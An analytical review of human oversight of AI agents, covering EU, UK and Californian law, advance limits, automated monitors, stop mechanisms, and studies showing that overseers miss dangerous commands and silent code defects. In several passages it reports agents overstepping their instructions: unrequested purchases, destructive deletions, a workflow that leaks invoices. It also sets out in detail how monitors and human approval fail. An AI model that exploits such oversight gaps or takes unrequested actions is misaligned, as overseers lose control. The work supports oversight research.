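Meaningful review also takes time. If the recruiter spends three minutes on each of the 1,900 rejections, the work takes 95 hours. At ten seconds each it takes just over five hours, but ten seconds hardly seems long enough to consider a whole application. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests capping reviewers' workload per shift and giving them the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends that at least two people independently review decisions with a high impact on someone's rights.

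Checking only a sample could save the retailer time and might be reasonable monitoring under the AI Act, since a sample of 200 could reveal that the agent is marking down career breaks. It would not satisfy Article 22, which gives the right to each applicant, because 1,700 people would still receive a decision that nobody had considered. The retailer could instead rely on an exception and offer human review to those who ask for it. Under the 2018 guidelines, automated sifting may be necessary for a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but the retailer would have a weaker case with 2,000.

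### Whether the rules suit agents

Article 14 assumes that people can follow what a system does and intervene in time. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider this assumption naive. An agent may act faster than people can follow and start sub-agents that interact with one another, and people have a limited understanding of how it makes decisions. An automatic kill switch works only if its designers can specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is difficult for a system built to handle new situations. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

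The retailer's agent could have all these problems. It might send 1,900 rejections in a few minutes. If it had misread the job description, the recruiter might first hear of the mistake from an angry applicant, after all the rejections had gone out. The recruiter could apologise and reopen the competition, unless the 20 jobs had gone to other people or the best rejected applicants had accepted work elsewhere.

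Yet the provider could prevent most of this by making the agent hold its rejections overnight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. If a provider cannot do this for a very fast agent, it should not, under the law, sell that agent for recruitment. This restriction seems reasonable in hiring, since nobody needs a rejection within minutes. It is less clearly reasonable for an agent that balances an electricity grid, where waiting for a person could itself cause harm.

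The objection about kill switches is also weaker against Article 14 than against automatic shutdown. The article requires a stop button or a similar control for a person to use, so nobody has to specify every trigger beforehand. But the person must still notice that something is wrong, and stopping an agent safely mid-task may require the kind of fallback that Shavit and colleagues recommend.

Article 26 of the Act seems to require deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify, while letting them choose how. Gardhouse and colleagues disagree, arguing that the Act is lenient on deployers because it requires providers to specify the measures but does not require deployers to implement them. Yet Article 26 obliges deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must describe the oversight measures. It also preserves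 their freedom to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense if implementation is optional.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough about how their models behave, and this criticism is harder to answer. The company that sells a screening agent has often built it on another company's model, and it needs detailed information about that model to help the recruiter interpret scores and recognise failures. The seller can test the finished agent, but tests may miss a weakness that the developer already knows about.

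The AI Act requires only that oversight be appropriate and proportionate, so it does not demand impossible oversight of fast agents, but it leaves providers unsure how much is enough. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. The missing standards may settle some of these questions for the AI Act.

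Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine an agent's main attraction, its ability to work alone. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues instead that oversight should cost a little at the start and save a great deal later. The retailer's 95 hours of reading is more than a small initial cost, though a discrimination claim could cost far more. Under the EDPS checklist, oversight cannot justify using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly, and its owner should fix the system before using it.

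### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so, as under EU law, token involvement does not stop a decision from counting as solely automated. When organisations judge whether the involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling produced the result.

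The consequences of failing are milder, because British law now generally allows machines to make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The retailer could let its agent reject applicants without prior review if it told them about the decision and let them make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The recruiter would then read perhaps 50 disputed applications rather than 1,900. That saves most of the labour but protects only the applicants who suspect a mistake and take the trouble to object.

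California set out a more detailed test in privacy regulations it adopted in 2025. The regulations cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making in matters such as hiring, and businesses already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027. A business is exempt from these rules if a person knows how to interpret the tool's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer in California that meets this test is therefore free of duties such as notifying applicants about the tool, whereas the EU's AI Act would require that notice even if a recruiter read every application carefully.

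## The case for limits set in advance

Green (2021) concludes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people mostly cannot check an algorithm's output reliably in individual cases, and that requiring them to try makes flawed systems look acceptable. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that cover government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that machines make alone, as the GDPR does, 14 emphasise officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people to check individual outputs. Lawmakers who require such checks assume that a competent person with enough time and authority will catch a system's mistakes.

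If that is right, people should exercise more of their control before a system acts, by deciding whether to use it and what it may do.

### Checks that people cannot perform

In the research Green reviews, people were poor at telling an algorithm's good predictions from its bad ones. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled tools that estimate a defendant's risk, but typically to detain people the tools had recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias but didn't remove it.

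Part of the problem is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to find its errors. However, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. People can also do better if they record their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's prediction. Green accepts that such measures may help but doubts that they can solve the problem.

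Most of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot look up. Some of an agent's actions are easier to judge, because a user knows at once if they did not want a plane ticket. Green's argument therefore seems weaker against approval of simple, concrete actions. It is stronger where the approver must assess work that the agent does better or faster than they could, such as a long change to a computer program.

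Requiring a human check can also reassure people about a system without resolving their doubts. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that such a tool is useless if it must not change any sentence, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

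Human oversight may also protect the people who chose a bad system from blame. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The city's police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief has acknowledged that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility because they put the system into use. More effective overseers would not remove this objection, and might make it harder to argue that an agency should not use such a system at all.

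### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions. They would first consider whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is, as Green believes police use of facial recognition is. They would then assess how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions mostly or entirely by itself. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone should decide. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if trials showed that it improved their decisions.

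An agency that wanted human overseers would need evidence that they could do the job. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the system, and continued monitoring after adoption. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

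Green's proposal mainly changes the burden of proof. Most of the policies Green studied let an agency answer doubts about an algorithm by adding human oversight, whereas the proposal would require the agency to fix the algorithm or stop using it.

A company could write a similar justification for an agent, though a public vote would be excessive for software that orders flour. But a single decision before deployment gives people less control over an agent than over a risk score. A risk score does one thing, which an agency can test on past cases, whereas an agent may take steps that nobody tested. People therefore also need a way to limit what the agent does once it is in use.

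### Overseeing an agent before it acts

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that intervening during or after an agent's actions has a structural limit that more attentive overseers could not remove. Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group, answering messages, scheduling meetings and declining requests at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Approving each action would take up the time she hoped to save, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she may discover a harm after it has built up.

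Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head regards supervising students as one of her main duties and would object to the pattern, but she could not see it from any single refusal. Approval prompts would not help much, because she would probably agree to each refusal.

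Baum and colleagues explain the failure with a distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Proximal reasons bear closely on one action, such as a slot being taken. Distal reasons are broader plans, values and commitments, such as the duty to supervise students. An agent can respond correctly to every proximal reason and still neglect a distal one. A human assistant would learn of the duty by working in the group, and the head could ask whether the assistant understood why it mattered. Neither method works reliably with an agent, so the head has to state the duty explicitly.

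She does this in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content.

| Content | What the head of the group might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep correspondence moving, and put students ahead of journalists when their requests compete |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may decline unsolicited invitations but may not forward unpublished manuscripts |
| Considerations for cases that no rule settles | Supervision and confidentiality matter more than a quick reply |
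| Escalation triggers | Ask me if you are unsure, or if you have declined three students in a week |

Developers must also build the agenda into the model or the software around it, because writing the agenda does not make the agent follow it. The head then repeatedly inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Inspection may show her commitments she had not thought to mention. For this to work, the software must let her express rules with exceptions, give her records she can realistically read, and apply her changes promptly.

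The argument for a structural limit is convincing for harms that build up from many small actions, but less so for rare, serious ones, because a user who approves five irreversible steps out of 100 still delegates most of the work. Baum and colleagues see structural limits and such approvals as complementary, with the escalation triggers determining when the agent must turn to a person.

### One purchasing agent, two arrangements

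Suppose a small chain of bakeries uses an agent to buy ingredients. The agent places about 60 orders a day, averaging $40 each, or $2,400 in total. If the manager has to approve every order and spends 30 seconds on each, approvals take half an hour a day.

The manager could instead list the approved suppliers and cap spending at $200 an order and $3,000 a day. The payment software enforces these limits, and the agent must ask before going beyond them. Every Saturday the manager reads a summary of the week's orders.

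| What the agent tries to do | With a prompt for every order | With limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder flour from the usual mill | The order waits for the manager | The order goes through |
| Buy a $900 plane ticket | The manager can stop it by reading the prompt | The software blocks the payment |
| Place all of the day's orders twice | Each duplicate looks normal, so the manager may approve it | Spending reaches the daily cap after 15 duplicates |
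| Buy cream from a new shop because the usual supplier has run out | The manager approves it | The agent asks the manager |
| Replace wheat flour with almond flour from an approved supplier | The manager may notice the change | The order goes through |
| Move orders gradually from local farms to a cheaper wholesaler that is also approved | Each order looks sensible | The manager may notice the trend on Saturday |

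The limits work well when software can check what makes an order wrong, such as the seller or the total. They also cap the possible loss. If every order were wrong and the manager noticed nothing for six working days, the bakeries would lose at most $18,000. With approval prompts, the loss depends on how carefully the manager reads them.

The almond flour shows the weakness of this arrangement. The manager never imagined that the agent would change a recipe, so there was no rule about ingredients, and a spending cap does not protect a customer with a nut allergy. An attentive approver could have prevented the harm. The manager could cover this case, and many others nobody has thought of, by requiring approval the first time the agent buys any product. That rule would produce a few prompts a month instead of 60 a day.

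Developers can also give agents sensible defaults for matters users do not mention. Shavit and colleagues give the example "users prefer if I don't spend their money", and suggest that an agent choose the least disruptive way to reach its goal. A default against spending might have stopped an agent from buying the plane ticket to Japan. It would help the bakeries less, because their agent's job is to spend money, and almond flour might even be cheaper.

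### Automated monitors

An order can stay within fixed limits and still make no sense, and people may not have time to read the agent's records. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers or users set up a second AI system to check that the agent's reasoning and actions fit the user's goals. Such a monitor is faster and cheaper than human review. It might flag almond flour as wrong for a plain bread recipe, even though nobody wrote a rule about it.

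Monitoring still costs money. Using the same model as the agent to read everything the agent writes may double the cost of running the model, and the cost rises further if the monitor also writes out its reasoning. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss some of the agent's errors. Recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the task correctly, so a smaller model may sometimes be enough. Shavit and colleagues nevertheless worry that deployers competing on price will cut back on monitoring.

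False alarms take up people's time as well. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of the bakeries' orders would send the manager three false alarms a day, which is manageable. At the same rate, a company whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would receive 500, and its staff might soon click through them as they would approval prompts.

A monitor also needs to see what the agent is doing, which may expose private messages, medical details or business plans. If the deployer stores this information, the user's privacy is at risk. People who know that a company is reading their sessions may censor themselves, even if the monitoring is only for their benefit. Shavit and colleagues also warn that authoritarian governments could use monitoring for centralised control.

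The hardest problem is that the same input may make both the agent and the monitor malfunction, so that nobody learns of the harm. This seems most likely when developers have trained the two systems similarly. Shavit and colleagues leave open how deployers can verify that a monitor works, especially if the agent is much more intelligent than the monitor, and how a monitor can look for harms that nobody has yet identified. A second monitor added to check the first would also need to be verified. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

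For these reasons, a monitor seems better as an addition to fixed limits than as a replacement. A spending cap in the payment software does not depend on a model's judgment, so it can still hold when the agent and the monitor make the same mistake. People can test a monitor on known errors, but success on those does not show that it will recognise new ones.

### Being able to stop

If limits and monitors both fail, someone or something has to stop the agent. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that the law on stopping agents should not start from human oversight, because that approach relies on a person where people are the least reliable part of the system and overlooks automatic stops, such as flight-control software that can overrule a pilot.

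Even a simple stop button can fail if it depends on people to press it. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston. Passengers walked past him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, although anyone could have pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind passengers about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may explain the faster response, which suggests that people can become more reliable when they know what to do.

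Perez wants the law to settle what can be stopped and at what risk, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are mostly easy to answer for the escalator, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the button. An agent is harder to stop because it runs in several places. Perez lists six where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the bakeries' model provider cuts off the model, orders the agent has already issued may still go through. If a supplier closes the agent's account, the agent may try another one. None of these measures reverses a payment already made.

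Existing law covers little of this. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards, company policies and other instruments for governing AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, provides for a stop button but doesn't specify who may order its use or when the system may restart.

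Perez proposes that each party that controls one of the six places keep a way to stop the agent there and use it when ordered. The parties would agree on a plan before deployment. In an emergency, a public authority could order companies that provide computing power or host models to halt a particular activity. The authority would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other users and state the conditions for restarting. The order would expire unless renewed.

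To find out how often anyone stops harmful AI systems, Perez had two language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and personally resolved some of their disagreements. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents in the final analysis, nothing stopped the system. Perez judged that a stop had been possible but absent in 632 incidents. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in the other 126. The pattern was reversed for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

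This supports a duty to build in a way to stop agents, but it is weak evidence about office agents. Of those 30 cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many cases in which someone stopped an agent before it did harm.

Perez's approach also depends on human judgment, since an official must decide when to issue an emergency order. But a stop can be designed to take effect when nobody pays attention. Perez discusses proposals for processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. The time-outs that Shavit and colleagues recommend follow the same principle. If the purchasing agent's authority lapsed every Saturday until the manager renewed it, a manager who forgot would run short of flour rather than leave the agent running unsupervised. The manager might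 still get into the habit of renewing it without checking what the agent had done.

### Who sets and revises the limits

Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete agenda, because a fact that supports an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, the head of the research group may let her agent decline unsolicited requests from journalists, and a long-standing collaborator may then write to her as a journalist. She can add an exception, but usually only after she has seen the need for it. Until then, the agent will turn away people she wants to meet or, if she loosens the rule, accept people she does not.

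Revising the limits also depends on the human attention that Green considers unreliable. A manager who skims 60 prompts a day may also skim a summary of 360 orders on Saturday. Reviewing a summary has some advantages, because nothing is held up while the manager reads and the summary can show totals and trends, but it happens after the orders have gone out. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their approach demands a lot of the person in charge, and they want employers and regulators to treat the time it takes as essential.

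Limits, like human overseers, can create a false sense of security. A company might write an impressive agenda, file regular inspection reports and change nothing about how its agent works. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They think their requirements make it easier to detect, but do not claim to prevent it. Green's demand for evidence would be useful here too. Before relying on a limit, the company could test whether the agent stays within it and whether the people who inspect the records notice known errors.

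Someone must also answer for the result. On Baum and colleagues' account, the person who sets the agenda owes an explanation to anyone the agent harms, even if she set it carefully and could not have foreseen the harm. She can explain without admitting blame, and may be able to show that her limits were reasonable. If the software failed to apply them, its provider must answer too. A student the agent kept turning away could therefore ask the head of the group why, and the head could not just reply that she had never seen the requests.

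Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone deploying high-risk agents that cannot yet meet their requirements, and they suspect that current agents generally cannot. Postponement would be too strict for the bakeries' agent, which has a spending cap and a rule about new products. It is more reasonable for an agent that decides who receives medical treatment, because a spending cap would not limit the harm and a weekly inspection could come too late for the patient.

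## Whether people catch an agent's harmful actions

Approval prompts protect people only if overseers refuse the harmful requests. Limits set in advance also require someone to notice when they fail. Much of the disagreement about oversight is therefore about how often overseers notice that something is wrong. Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied this question in people who supervised automated factories and aircraft.

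### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines automated industrial plants that a person supervises. Engineers automate these plants partly because they consider human operators unreliable. The engineers then leave operators the tasks that could not be automated, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks can be harder than running the plant by hand.

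Watching is hard because people cannot stay attentive when nothing happens. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display with very few events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

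Taking over is hard because an operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only watched the system lacks this picture when it fails, and their skills may have faded too.

A more serious irony, according to Bainbridge, is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer considers more factors and works faster, so the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls checking the decisions "an impossible task". Green reached a similar conclusion about government algorithms almost forty years later.

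The half-hour limit may not apply to overseeing agents, because a user who gets a prompt every minute has plenty to respond to. The log is a closer comparison, because a user can approve a hundred prompts without taking in what they say, just as an operator can copy down a hundred readings without taking them in.

### How overseeing agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to agents, arguing that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

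A user who oversees an agent wants the task finished, and every action they refuse delays their own work. The agent also produces plans, reasoning, commands and messages to other agents faster than anyone can follow, and the user may have to connect several of these to judge a single action.

Users develop approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Automation bias adds to the problem, especially if users see the agent's proposal before forming their own view.

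Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions went through automatically. Some users had switched off all approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

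People who stop following an agent's work also lose what psychologists call situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies. They may then be unable to judge a prompt even if they read it carefully. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, to notice trouble while an agent was working.

Developers often train models on people's reactions to their output. If a developer treats a tired user's approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

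The link to training is a prediction that depends on developers using approvals in this way. Mitchell and colleagues also draw much of their evidence for the earlier links from older kinds of automation and from users' self-reports. But if those links hold, people should miss many harmful actions, and miss more as approval prompts accumulate.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Before Anthropic made an automated monitor the default in its coding agent in August 2026, it tested whether people catch an agent's harmful actions. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not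 that the study was about approvals.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated monitor blocked 937 (89.0%). The monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the monitor allowed.

| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
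| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining the monitor with the tester's judgment would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those that it missed. The commands that the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so the testers were a poor backup.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate did not change. The drop in refusals fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason the testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% of them even early on. They may have expected every prompt to be harmless, failed to understand the commands, or not cared much about the result.

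A catch rate this low removes most of the benefit of approval. If an agent takes five irreversible steps, each with a 1% chance of error, about 4.9% of runs will include an irreversible error. An overseer who catches 13.6% of the errors reduces that share only to about 4.2%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would lose nothing if a command deleted files. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, though one with a deadline might not. Faster testers may also have been less careful and more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline over a session.

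The comparison probably favours the monitor in some ways. Anthropic built it to block irreversible and destructive actions, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of these. The company's report of the experiment also gives no figure for harmless commands that the monitor blocked, which matters because a monitor that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless.

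Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent and says that business customers who use the monitor complete about 25% more code changes. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that the monitor was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

None of these doubts seems large enough to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points for obviously dangerous commands. They matter more to the finding that people add almost nothing, because the testers saw every prompt. People shown only the few actions that a monitor could not classify would have fewer to read and more reason to expect trouble.

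### What users do with real prompts

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to act. We can learn little from this figure alone about how carefully they check the requests, because almost all of them may be safe. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single actions. That is plausible, but people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to refuse a safe command.

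Users' settings are clearer evidence that many do not want to review each action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and under the automated monitor. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, taken only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the ten-point severity scale, deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those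 with the automated monitor.

These percentages do not show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose users run 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 monitored ones, and 12 of each contain serious harm, so the two arrangements are equally safe. If the safety systems flag 190 manual sessions and 500 monitored ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% (12 in 190) and 2.4% (12 in 500), the same figures Anthropic reported.

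Users also chose which arrangement to work under. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, manual approval would look more dangerous than it is. But monitored sessions may run longer, giving the agent more chances to do harm, which would make the monitor look worse than it is. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but supports it only weakly.

### Mistakes that look like good work

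Many of an agent's mistakes are less obvious than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

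Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the oversight worked. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect, compared with 10.8 minutes on those where they succeeded.

Making an agent's work easier to review can increase this false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In a study of 12 people, they compared it with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy barely changed (77% compared with 73%). When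 they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to the overconfidence. The display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent concluded it was, even if the agent's reasoning was wrong. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. Still, it shows why designers should measure the errors people catch as well as how much they like a display.

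### Showing what an action will do

A prompt can also be hard to judge because the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a file and then asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a prompt that shows only the last step looks harmless.

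Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
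| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the overall effect may have helped further, but the difference from the full log was small enough to be due to chance.

The best prompt let people catch about three-quarters of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. However, half of the requests were unsafe and each participant saw only 12, so they had good reason to stay alert. In ordinary use, where nearly every request is harmless, the delays and wrong refusals would be more noticeable. At the rates in the study, a user who received 100 harmless requests would spend about 55 minutes on them and wrongly refuse 14 with the best prompt, compared with about 27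 minutes and eight wrong refusals with the simplest.

Plain language does not guarantee good decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these.

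Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. The group chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. An "ask first" rule does not set a limit in advance because it returns the decision to the user, although a fixed spending cap still would.

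For a third group, a model selected which actions needed a person's approval. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Not every approval was a mistake. When the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people in the first group agreed, and some probably welcomed the help.

### Changing the overseer's task

Mitchell and colleagues accept that people oversee agents badly under current arrangements, but conclude that developers and employers should change these. They propose many measures, including having overseers record their own view first, reviewing actions in batches, planting errors, scheduling breaks and separating the overseer from the user.

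Recording one's own view first is meant to stop the agent's proposal from shaping the overseer's judgment. For example, a bakery manager could write down a rough cost for the week's flour before opening the agent's order. This suits decisions the overseer could make alone, but it makes less sense for a technical command, because the user may have no idea what the agent should run next. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

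With batch review, the agent finishes a coherent piece of work and the overseer examines it as a whole. For example, an agent might draft 20 emails and hold them until someone has read them all. The overseer is interrupted once instead of 20 times and can notice patterns across the emails.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested how often users should check an agent during a long task. If users check only at the end, one early mistake may force them to redo everything, but checking every step wastes time. The researchers built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people, this reduced the average time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The researchers did not measure whether the checks prevented harm.

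An employer can use planted errors to find out when an overseer needs a break, different work or more training. If one request in 100 were planted, someone who handled 100 requests a day would see 20 planted errors in 20 working days. That is enough to tell fairly reliably whether an overseer catches 80% of errors or only half.

Planted errors might also keep people alert, but the effect may be brief. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the visible failures were not planted as tests, but the results suggest that the effect of a single reminder would not last long. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they would stop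 trusting the system. Telling overseers that some errors are tests might reduce this problem.

Breaks can help only with the part of the problem that fatigue causes. Even if Anthropic's testers had all stayed as alert as they were early in the session, they would have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions may help more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to show that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. The result comes from modelling rather than an experiment with people, but it follows from the simple assumption that each extra prompt uses some of the attention available for the next.

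Separating the roles of user and overseer means that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. An independent overseer can refuse a request without delaying their own project. But they may not know what the user wanted, and employing them costs money. If they do nothing but review, their job may become what Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible". Mitchell and colleagues would therefore combine separate roles with other measures, such as shifts and rewards for careful work.

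Several of these measures also require employers to record how overseers behave. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Overseers might respond by trying to look careful in the data, for example by waiting 30 seconds before approving a request they have not read.

### Objections to redesigning oversight

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that the problem will fade as users get used to agents, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

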